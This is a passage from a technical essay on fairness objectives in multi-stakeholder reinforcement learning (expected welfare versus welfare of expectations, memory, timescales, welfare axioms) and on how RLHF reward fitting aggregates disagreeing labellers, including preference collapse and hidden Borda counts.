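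The same pattern appeared when students could divide the prize itself and a coin decided whether their division or a fixed one would apply. Suppose the fixed division gives A all $10. The student can equalise A's and B's prospects by giving B all $10, but an equal split gives the best results, with an expected welfare of 3.75 instead of 2.5 on the Gini function. Students tended to offset the fixed division at first, which does not maximise expected welfare, and then to abandon that ex ante plan for an equal split once they knew that their own division would apply.

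### From what people choose to what is fair

About half the dictators in Amsterdam and Maryland kept everything, but they gained by doing so, which makes their choices weak evidence about what is fair. The ticket experiment gives better evidence because the students making the choices had nothing to gain. It also challenges one defence of the expected sum, which holds that lotteries appeal to people because they keep prejudice out. The students divided their tickets in private, between families they couldn't tell apart, so there was no prejudice to guard against. Nearly half the time, they still turned down an extra $5 for a poor family. A defender of the sum can reply that the students were applying a habit from situations where prejudice does matter, but then has to count a very common judgement as a mistake.

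The reversals make that reply more plausible. Students who said they wanted equal chances wrote plans that gave one family much better odds than the other. They may have miscalculated the overall odds, or they may believe that each decision should treat people equally, whatever the overall odds. Andreoni and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right. Telling students the overall odds of their plans and letting them revise would help to distinguish the two. If most students corrected their plans, their considered view would support equal overall chances and a promise to abide by the draw. If they didn't, their idea of fairness would apply to each decision separately, and no objective that scores only the overall lottery could represent it.

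People's answers depend heavily on when they are asked. In the first rounds of the experiment, students who already knew that one of their tickets had won were 34 percentage points less likely to equalise overall chances than students who chose before the draw. A larger survey wouldn't settle which of these opinions should count, so a designer who wants a system to follow popular opinion must still decide between them.

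Whether people accept a result also matters because their reaction can change the expected sum. If patients who lose a fair draw for a kidney accept the result, while patients who lose a biased one sue the hospital, even a hospital that cares only about the expected sum has a reason to hold the fair draw. But acceptance depends on what patients believe, so they would accept a rigged draw just as readily if nobody found out, even though it would still be unfair.

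## Fair policies in reinforcement learning with many stakeholders

Engineers who train a system for many stakeholders must choose between the welfare of expectations (SER), which corresponds to ex ante fairness, and expected welfare (ESR), which corresponds to ex post fairness. The choice affects what the system learns to do and how hard it is to train.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Kim and colleagues compare the two objectives in a problem where a system acts on behalf of A and B. It can favour A, which gives returns of (9, 1), favour B, which gives (1, 9), or compromise, which gives (4, 4). Welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the returns.

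| Policy | Expected returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour A | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always compromise | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Favour A or B, half each | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

The random mixture is best under SER, and the compromise is best under ESR. No weighted sum selects the compromise. With equal weights it scores 8, while favouring either person scores 10. Unequal weights only increase the advantage of favouring the person with more weight.

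Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated taxi that had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a town. The taxi trained on ESR served both groups in each episode, while the one trained on SER served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one episode, a taxi had served the first group three times by step 25. The ESR policy then switched to the other group, but the SER policy continued with the first.

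They also propose objectives between ESR and SER, which apply one concave function to each person's return in an episode and another to the averages. A parameter α sets the objective, with ESR at 0 and SER at 1. In the example with A and B, the compromise and the random mixture tie at α = 0.5.

Fan and colleagues reject scalarised expected returns (SER) because a policy can be fair under SER even when every episode is unfair. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) use SER in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, maximising a Gini welfare function of expected returns for a fixed group of users. They accept that the fairest policy may have to randomise.

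Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, stating that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why expected welfare and the welfare of expectations can disagree, but not which of them is fair. Jensen's inequality even counts against this claim, because if W is concave, a policy with an expected welfare of 0.45 must have a welfare of expectations of at least 0.45. The reverse doesn't hold, as the coin toss for an indivisible good showed.

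Their own method also trains on expected welfare (ESR), the objective they reject. It leaves a finished system unchanged and adds a second network, QFair, that adjusts the probabilities of the system's actions. QFair learns from the telescoping reward, which adds up to the welfare of each episode, so its average over episodes is expected welfare. Their theorem contains this formula, but they then treat it as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns (SER). With a Gini function, the two differ whenever the ranking of the stakeholders varies from one episode to the next. They evaluate the results in a simulation of sea otters and abalone by averaging the returns over 100 runs and applying W to the averages, which measures SER instead of the ESR objective used in training.

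Their results are also mixed. In a simulated farm with four crops, QFair raised one system's total reward from about 700 to 804, but the return from the least harvested crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. A system trained on the Gini function from the beginning earned 52 from its least harvested crop and 483 in total.

Diamond makes the better argument for SER. When a good can't be shared, only SER gives the system a reason not to favour the same person every time.

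### Why SER needs a search over whole policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy one state at a time. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so the system can find the best action in each state without reconsidering its choices in other states. The mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality justifies this shortcut.

Under SER the shortcut fails, because the importance of a reward for A depends on how much A can expect from the policy as a whole. Suppose W is the geometric mean and a system gives the good to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time. A small gain in B's expected return then raises W nine times as much as the same gain for A. If the system responds by always giving the good to B, a small gain for A becomes the more valuable one. The system therefore has to adjust its probabilities in small steps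 or work them all out together.

One can do the latter by choosing frequencies instead of actions. Let d(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. Person i's expected return is then

E[uᵢ] = Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The frequencies must be consistent, which means that the system acts in each state as often as it arrives there. Both the returns and these conditions are linear in d, so maximising a concave W is a convex problem. Such problems have no inferior local peaks where a search could get stuck. The solution also gives the policy, since the probability of an action in a state is its share of the total frequency for that state. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the chances of favouring A, compromising and favouring B, the system maximises

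log(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃),

and the solution is p₁ = p₃ = ½.

In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy here that looks only at the current state and needs no memory, although it may have to randomise. They also give an example in which the best plan from the starting state includes an action that is no longer best once the system reaches the state where it should take it. Critics of Diamond's coin describe the same inconsistency. The problem disappears for systems that run indefinitely and maximise a function of long-run average rewards, if the system can always get back to the states that matter.

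### Why ESR needs a memory

ESR has the opposite difficulty. In a single decision, the system can score each action separately, but in a longer episode the best action depends on what people have already received. Kim and colleagues change their example so that A has earned 2 before the choice. The three actions now end in (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so favouring B is now better than compromising.

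An example from Fan and colleagues shows how much welfare a system can lose by ignoring past rewards. A random user out of n receives a reward of 1. The system then has to choose one user to leave out, and all the others receive 1. If it remembers who received the first reward, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it uses only the current state, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves one user with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0. With ten users, the best policy without memory has an expected welfare of 0.1, compared with 1 for a policy that remembers.

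SER doesn't capture this difference. Choosing at random whom to leave out gives each user an expected return of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as the careful policy. Yet in nine episodes out of ten, one user gets 2 and another gets nothing.

Adding everyone's returns so far to the state solves the problem in principle, but the number of possible states can become enormous. Fan and colleagues prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable for the geometric mean. Suppose a system hands out a series of items, each worth a different amount to different users. Even if the system knows every value and nothing depends on chance, finding the best policy amounts to dividing indivisible items so as to maximise Nash welfare. That problem is *APX-hard*, meaning that there is a level of accuracy no efficient method can always reach, unless P = NP.

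The same problem is much easier under SER. A randomized policy can give someone a 30% chance of an item, which counts as 30% of its value, so the system can treat the items as divisible. In each episode, though, one person still gets the whole item and the others go without it.

### Welfare Q-learning

Standard Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. This number estimates the total reward the system will collect after taking action a in state s. In *Welfare Q-learning*, which Fan and colleagues propose for ESR, each entry is a list with one estimate per person.

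1. At the start of an episode, set the list of returns so far, R, to zero for everyone.
2. In state s, usually take the action a with the highest W(R + Q(s, a)). Occasionally take a random action, to learn about the alternatives.
3. Observe the list of rewards r and the next state s′.
4. Find the action a* with the highest W(Q(s′, a*)).
5. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*), where γ is the discount factor.
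6. Add r to R, and continue from step 2 until the episode ends.

(The full algorithm also discounts the later rewards in steps 2 and 6.)

The system takes past returns into account when it acts but not when it updates its estimates, so it can miss a fair solution. Suppose it hands out two goods, one after the other. Each time, it can give the good to A or B, who then gets 1, or share it wastefully, so that each gets 0.45. Taking turns would give both people 1. But when the system updates its estimates for the first good, it calculates future returns as if it will share the second, because sharing is the only action with a geometric mean above zero when past returns are ignored. The estimated result of giving the first good to A is therefore (1.45, 0.45), which has a geometric mean of 0.81. Sharing twice scores 0.9, so the system shares both goods.

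The estimates also average over chance. If the environment offers a coin toss for one good, the system learns to estimate its returns as about (0.5, 0.5) and chooses it over a guaranteed 0.45 each, although the expected welfare of the toss is 0. Fan and colleagues used a lottery of this kind to argue for ESR, but where much depends on chance, their method can make the same choices as SER.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but they argue that its estimates always converge because each round of updates brings any two tables of estimates closer together. This step of the proof fails when two actions nearly tie. If the estimates for two actions are (4, 1) and (1, 4), a tiny change in one number can change which list the system uses to update the previous state, and the two lists are far apart.

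Welfare Q-learning still did well in simulations. In a taxi problem with several routes, it achieved the highest average Nash welfare of the methods tested and the second-highest total reward. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of rewards achieved the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured the shortest routes. Training a separate policy for each route and switching between them every 227 steps worked almost as well as Welfare Q-learning. Switching worked less well in another simulation, where an agent collected gold, gems and swords, because the agent ignored nearby resources. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50, the weighted-sum agent pursued swords and neglected gems, while Welfare Q-learning collected about the same mix as before.

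In their experiments, Fan and colleagues maximise the sum of logarithms, which is easier to compute than the geometric mean, and call the two equivalent. They rank outcomes the same way when there is no uncertainty, but when outcomes are uncertain, the average sum of logarithms does not favour policies under which people do well or badly together.

### What averages hide

Singh and colleagues used 183 training runs in Craftax, a survival game, to test how much the choice of objective matters. They measured breaches of ethical rules, not how benefits were shared, but a similar question arises about whether good episodes can make up for a bad one. Their main rule counted killing a harmless creature as a violation, even though doing so gave the agent easy food.

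The experiment compared four methods. One used fixed penalties for violations, and another used a weighted sum of score and violations, with various weights. The *Lagrangian* method adjusted the penalty until the average number of violations met a target. The expected scalarised returns (ESR) method gave the agent almost no credit for its game score once an episode exceeded its budget of violations. On a graph of average score against average violations, all four methods lay on the same curve, but three agents with similar scores had different results in individual episodes.

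| Method | Average score | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of one | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The weighted sum looks worst, but its agent also scored higher and committed almost twice as many violations on average (0.0030 per step against 0.0017 for ESR), so the comparison isn't clean. The Lagrangian agent is a better match, with nearly the same score as ESR and 0.0016 violations per step, and ESR's advantage over it is small. That advantage was larger under a rule that limited how much wood the agent could cut, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with ESR and 3.73 with the Lagrangian, at similar scores. Singh and colleagues ran each setting only three times, in one game, and one of the runs with the wood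 rule collapsed.

They also checked whether the ESR agent did better only because it could see its running totals. A weighted-sum agent with the same information had about as many violations in its worst episodes as an ordinary one with a similar score, so the ESR agent's advantage seems to come from its objective.

Each agent's average return can hide unequal treatment on individual days. Average returns and average violations depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, and a random policy without memory can match any achievable set of frequencies. Suppose an auditor compares two scheduling systems, and patients A and B each wait half an hour on average under both. One system makes both patients wait half an hour every day. The other tosses a coin each morning to decide who waits an hour and who goes straight in. Average waits are the same under both systems, so the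 auditor also needs the gap between the patients on each day, or the results on the worst tenth of days.

Daily results can mislead too, because the gap each day would still be one hour if the second system always made B wait. To catch both problems, an audit has to report each person's average over many runs and the spread of results within each run.

### The same people or new people

With many stakeholders, whether the same people are affected each time the policy runs matters more to the choice between scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) than how often it runs. The usual advice is to choose by how often the policy will run.

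Suppose a delivery company serves the same hundred households every day. A household that gets poor service today can get better service tomorrow. The company can allow for this without SER by treating a whole month as one episode and applying W to the monthly totals, which rewards the system for keeping track of past service and taking turns among households. Taking turns also evens things out more reliably than chance. If A and B take turns receiving 100 goods, they finish level, whereas if they toss a coin for each one, one of them ends up about eight goods ahead on average.

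Most patients visit an emergency department only once, so good luck for tomorrow's patients doesn't help today's. Scalarised expected returns (SER) are also harder to define in this setting, because each entry in the list of expected returns has to represent someone. Since the patients change every day, an entry can only represent a role, such as the second person in the queue. Equal averages across roles don't show that each patient had a fair chance. The designer can still aim for fair results within each episode, and use a lottery when a treatment can't be shared.

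Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that several timescales can matter in the same problem. A toxic substance can harm a worker through one large dose, through the total over a month, or through years of low exposure. They match the first harm to an objective that applies the utility function to the rewards at each step, the second to ESR, and the third to SER.

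One example is a 30-day rota for three workers and three tasks. Apart from some random variation, a worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the worker's skill. The toxicities are 70, 25 and 10, and the skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. Harm rises steeply around 25 units a day and 400 a month. Training on the step-by-step objective produced a rota that gave the most toxic task to the most skilled worker. The daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25, but 17.5 a day adds up to 525 a month. Training on ESR rotated the workers so that each stayed near 400. Training on SER kept two workers below 400 at the expense of the least skilled one.

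This result is probably due to the utility function rather than to SER. Ignoring random variation, no rota can keep all three workers at 400, and the most even one gives each of them about 406. Mertens and colleagues score each worker on an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that drops steeply around 400. Three workers at 406 score about 1.4 in total, whereas two safe workers and one badly exposed worker score nearly 2. The monthly totals vary too little for averaging to change this order, so sacrificing one worker also scores higher under ESR. The ESR training used a different algorithm and probably didn't find that policy. If W were the minimum, the even rota would score higher under both objectives.

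### Fairness along the way

Longer episodes create a new problem, because a policy can be fair by the end of an episode but unfair until then. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries, A and B. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, B has no vaccine for the first two months.

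The definitions differ in when fairness is assessed. *Long-term* fairness is assessed only at the end, *periodic* fairness at regular intervals, *anytime* fairness at every step, and *bounded* fairness whenever some condition holds, such as after every million doses. If W is the smaller of the two countries' running totals, the first plan's monthly scores are 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, and the second plan's are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. The plans tie on long-term fairness, but the second is better on periodic fairness.

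Scoring each month separately doesn't show whether the same person keeps falling behind. If A is behind in March and B is behind by the same amount in April, the monthly scores are the same as if A were behind in both months. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up each person's advantage or disadvantage over time before combining the totals across people.

A system that pursues any of these aims has to remember the past. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, used countries' earlier allocations as an input to its allocation algorithm. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough for some measures of how people are doing but not for others. For example, a finite memory can't hold a running total that may grow without limit, though real systems usually stop running long before this matters.

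They also found a way for the system to learn faster from limited experience. In their simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers and wastes it if the chosen customer isn't at the counter. When the shop serves a customer who has had one doughnut, the system can also calculate how fair the same decision would have been if that customer had already had five. It doesn't need to try this out, because past servings affect the fairness score but not who comes to the counter. With these imagined histories, the system learned fairer policies than several others that also had a memory.

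Alamdari and colleagues rate a policy by its average score across episodes, so their approach is a form of expected scalarised returns (ESR). Their doughnut shop example keeps a record of what people received but not of the chances they had. Epstein and Segal's rule would require a record of both.

### Choosing the welfare function

Neither SER nor ESR determines which W to use. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for choosing it. A policy that gives someone more and nobody less must be better. Swapping people's names must make no difference. If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good. The ranking of two policies must depend only on the ratio of each person's expected return under one policy to their expected return under the other. Mandal and Gan prove that, if the system always has at least four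 actions, only the product of people's expected returns, or a measure that ranks policies in the same order, satisfies all four axioms.

The minimum fails the first axiom because it doesn't rise when only a better-off person gains. The Gini function fails the axiom about ratios. Under (3x₁ + x₂)/4, expected returns of (4, 4) score 4 and (2, 9) score 3.75. If we measure B's returns in units four times as large, the pairs become (4, 1) and (2, 2.25), which score 1.75 and about 2.06, so the order reverses. The product ranks the second pair higher in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it if each person's units are arbitrary. If the returns count parcels, nobody has a reason to rescale B's, and the Gini function's sensitivity to the gap between A and B is not a flaw.

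The axiom about ratios also assumes SER. Tossing a coin for a good gives each person the same expected return as dividing it equally without waste, so every ratio is 1 and the axiom requires the two policies to be equally good. Anyone who cares about equal results will reject the axiom. Mandal and Gan's theorem therefore helps a designer who has already chosen SER, but doesn't support that choice.

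They also prove that the product can be hard to learn. They measure this difficulty by the system's total shortfall from the best policy over all the episodes in which it learns. For the product, this shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of people, while their upper limits for the minimum and the Gini function don't depend on that number. Much of this growth occurs because the product itself can grow with each added person. If each person can earn up to 10 per episode, the product for five people can reach 100,000, but the minimum can't exceed 10.

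### An equal say in the decisions

The objectives so far depend on what people receive under a policy. One could instead hold that fairness requires giving people an equal say in what the system does. This *procedural fairness* is easiest to study in a *bandit*, a learning problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among the same options and gradually learns what each option gives each person. With n people, each could control 1/n of the choices, and the system would use each person's share for the option that is best for that person.

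In Moulin's radio example, this rule gives each station airtime in proportion to its fans, as the geometric mean does. In the example with returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), A and B would each use their half of the choices to favour themselves, so each would expect 5. The same mixture is optimal under SER. But if the compromise gave (8, 8) instead of (4, 4), A and B would still each choose 9 for themselves and expect only 5, whereas the compromise would be optimal under both SER and ESR.

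An equal say can therefore make everybody worse off, unless people can negotiate over how to use their shares. It also takes into account whether each person was consulted, which no function of returns can capture. If A and B happen to like the same option best, a system that consults only A will give B the same return as one that consults them both.

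## How standard RLHF combines people who disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, turn many such judgements into a reward, and train a language model to produce answers with high reward. When people disagree, the method determines how much each side counts, even if nobody chose a rule for this.

### From comparisons to a trained model

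Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a labeller, picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer y a score r(y). They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a labeller prefers X to Y is

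e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Finally, developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here y is an answer sampled from the trained model π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. A penalty of strength β limits this movement, because a model that is optimized too strongly for reward starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

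Standard RLHF combines people's preferences at two points. The reward model gives each answer a single score and has no record of who chose what, so fitting it has to merge conflicting choices. Training then averages that score over sampled answers, so an answer that suits A can make up for one that fails B. The fitted reward therefore takes the place of W in expected welfare, E[W(u)].

### A 60/40 split

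Suppose 60% of users want answer X and 40% want answer Y. Each user gets a utility of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. The comparisons split 60 to 40, so the fitted reward gap r(X) − r(Y) is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to give X or Y, the trained model's odds of giving X are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version of this formula for two answers. The formula also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular variant without a separate reward model. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

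| Penalty strength β | Share of X, neutral starting model | Share of X, starting model that gives Y 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, training makes a neutral starting model match the users' split only because the exponential in the policy undoes the logarithm in the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give X. Like an entropy bonus, the penalty can favour a mixture because it depends on the model's own probabilities. But developers choose β to keep the writing good and to protect against errors in the reward model, so the minority's share depends on β and the starting model's probabilities, not on any judgement about fairness.

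Even a tiny majority can determine nearly all of a model's answers. If users split 51 to 49, a neutral starting model trained at β = 0.01 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse* and show that it can occur even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. They cite earlier findings that language models often assign more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion. Developers can reduce the effect by stopping training early, so real models may be less one-sided than the formula predicts.

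Favouring the majority this strongly is sometimes right. If X is the correct answer and labellers make a mistake 40% of the time, a model that gives X 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60%. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagree on about 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random error. But the pooled comparisons look the same whether 40% of people want Y or everyone wants X and chooses Y by mistake 40% of the time.

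*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often replace the labellers' votes with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. A 60/40 split then produces the same data as a unanimous vote.

### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by *Borda count* if labellers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any reward. Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each answer by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives.

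At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal that answer's average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score.

Suppose there is also a third answer, Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y. The 60% rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
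|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest reward, about 0.31 above X, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. With β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the trained model gives Y about 95% of the time, whereas it gave X 98% of the time before Z appeared.

Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves. Y overtook X only by beating its own paraphrase, though it could be defended as everybody's first or second choice. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the outcome can depend on which ones the developers happened to sample. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

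Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Z is instead a bad answer that everyone ranks last. X then wins 80% of its comparisons on average and Y wins 70%. If Y's supporters pretend to prefer Z to X, X's average drops to 60% and Y ranks first at 70%.

### Unanimous preferences that the reward reverses

If everyone prefers Y to Z, a Borda count at least ranks Y higher, because Y's average win rate is higher. But a real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of such features. It proves that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad class of similar methods violate two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires the reward to rank one answer above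 another whenever everybody does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward to agree with the majority on every pair, if some weighted sum can do so.

The counterexample that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) analyse in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* uses only two features. Answers a, b and c have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group values the sum of the two features, so it ranks the answers a, b, c. The smaller group wants as little as possible of the first feature, so it ranks them c, b, a. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which requires putting all the weight on the first feature.

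Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, with c's at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c, the larger group because its features add up to 0.01 instead of 0, and the smaller group because it has less of the first feature. But the disputed comparisons between very different answers dominate the fit, so nearly all the weight stays on the first feature and the copy scores lower than c. The larger group's weights would have matched the majority on every pair, so the fit violates the second axiom too.

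The theorem doesn't establish how often such reversals happen or how much harm they do. In this example the harm is slight, because c and its copy are nearly identical and have almost the same score. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also show that it holds for weighted sums when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but majority consistency can fail even then.

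In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead enforce both axioms by adding a separate correction to each answer's score. These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a developer can score new answers only with the weighted sum. On a real dataset, their method's weighted sum violated the axioms about 16% less often than the standard fit did.

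Some disagreements don't fit any single reward. Suppose a third of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 3, 1, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of people then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A reward that matched these proportions would have to score 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, each by log 2, which is impossible.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features let the reward model tell more answers apart but can also expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, the best fit often came from an intermediate number of features. A poor fit can still be fair. In this cycle the fitted scores are all equal, so a neutral starting model would keep giving each answer a third of the time.

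### How far the reward departs from average utility

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users each gain 0.1 in utility from this change and the other 20% each lose 1. Average utility then falls by 0.12, so a utilitarian should object to the change as much as an egalitarian does.

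In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a reward that ranks answers by average utility. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, while their utilities describe answers that people get for certain. They infer the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a labeller who gains 1 from X picks it 73% of the time, and one who gains 10 picks it almost always. But labellers may choose consistently because they are sure which answer they like better, even if they have little at stake, so Sen's doubt about whether such utilities measure well-being applies here too.

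Under these assumptions, the standard fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from X instead of Y, and 30% lose 10. The average user loses 2.3, but X still wins about 51% of comparisons because the 70% choose it 73% of the time. The fitted reward therefore slightly favours X. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 changes almost nothing, since the 30% already choose Y nearly every time.

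More generally, when features follow a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted weights are proportional to an average of individuals' weights in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to 0 for someone who always makes the same choice. People with extremely strong preferences still have some influence on the standard fit, though it is limited, so Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores them. If it had ignored the 30%, X would have won 73% of comparisons.

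The *sign estimator* fits scores to agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between the scores. Aouad and colleagues prove that it recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. They tested it with a language model that imitated 200 survey respondents and judged 43,834 pairs of answers. Although the symmetry condition didn't hold in this test, the sign estimator ranked 8.2% of pairs differently from average utility, compared with 11.6% for the standard reward.

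The sign estimator doesn't help in the 70/30 example, however, because X wins 51% of comparisons and the estimator picks X as well. A minority with a lot at stake violates the symmetry condition, and average utility and majority opinion differ most in such cases. To protect such a minority, developers need information beyond pooled choices. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose can reveal how strongly they feel.

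### Calculating what each person gets

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the developer knows everyone's utilities and calculate each person's welfare under the finished model. They define welfare as the utility a person can expect from the model minus the utility she can expect from a random choice between two answers. In the 60/40 example, if the model gives X with probability p, each user who wants X has a welfare of p − ½ and each user who wants Y has a welfare of ½ − p.

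The main result extends this to any number of questions. A model's *impact* is a list of how far its choices shift each feature of the answers on average, and everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of those shifts. Total welfare is therefore highest at the edge of what is achievable, where the model always gives the answer with the higher average utility, which here is X.

The developer can also maximise total welfare subject to a limit on harm. If nobody's expected welfare may fall more than 0.2 below what a random choice would give them, the best p is 0.7. Y's supporters then get their answer 30% of the time because the developer explicitly decided how much harm is acceptable, not because of β. The limit applies only to expected welfare, so any one person may still get the answer they don't want. Applying it also requires developers to know whose preferences are whose, which standard RLHF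 doesn't record.

### The case for pooling

Where people have equal amounts at stake, as in the 60/40 example, the answer with the highest fitted reward also has the highest total utility. Pooling is then efficient, and it is symmetric between persons. (Somebody who labels twice as many comparisons does count twice, unless the developers correct for it.)

The best argument for pooling is that a chatbot answers many prompts. Suppose each user sends 100 prompts, and users split 60 to 40 on each. The table shows how many preferred answers a user can expect if the starting model is neutral.

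| Penalty strength β | Everyone, if the majority changes at random | The 60%, if the majority never changes | The 40%, if the majority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 98 | 2 |
| No penalty | 60 | 100 | 0 |

If everyone is in the majority on some prompts and in the minority on others, always giving the majority's answer gives every user a better chance of getting the answers they prefer than matching the 60/40 split on each prompt. The results are also fairly even, with about 95% of users getting between 50 and 70 preferred answers. Someone who cares about fair chances or fair results therefore has little reason to object.

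The argument fails when the same people keep losing, as they may on questions of religion, politics or dialect. Users still get 60 preferred answers on average, but some get all 100 and others none. It also fails when one prompt matters far more than the rest. A student who never hears about a grant that would have paid for college gains little from getting her preferred wording in 60 other answers. And it fails when the labellers are unlike the people the answers affect, because pooling includes only the labellers' preferences.

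Pooled comparisons don't show whether the same people are in the minority on every prompt. If labellers split 60 to 40 each time, the fitted rewards and the trained model are the same whether the minority is always the same people or changes from prompt to prompt. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to record which labeller made each choice and compare their choices across prompts.

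## Rules that choose a fair lottery over a language model's answers

For a given prompt, a trained language model is a lottery over answers, because it gives each possible answer some probability. Standard RLHF sets those probabilities indirectly, through the penalty strength and the starting model. A developer could instead decide which lottery would be fair and train the model to produce it.

### Five rules for one disagreement

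Suppose again that 60% of users get 1 from answer X and 0 from Y, and the other 40% get the reverse. If the model gives X with probability p, members of the larger group expect p and members of the smaller group expect 1 − p.

The *expected sum*, divided by the number of users, is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), so the best model always gives X.

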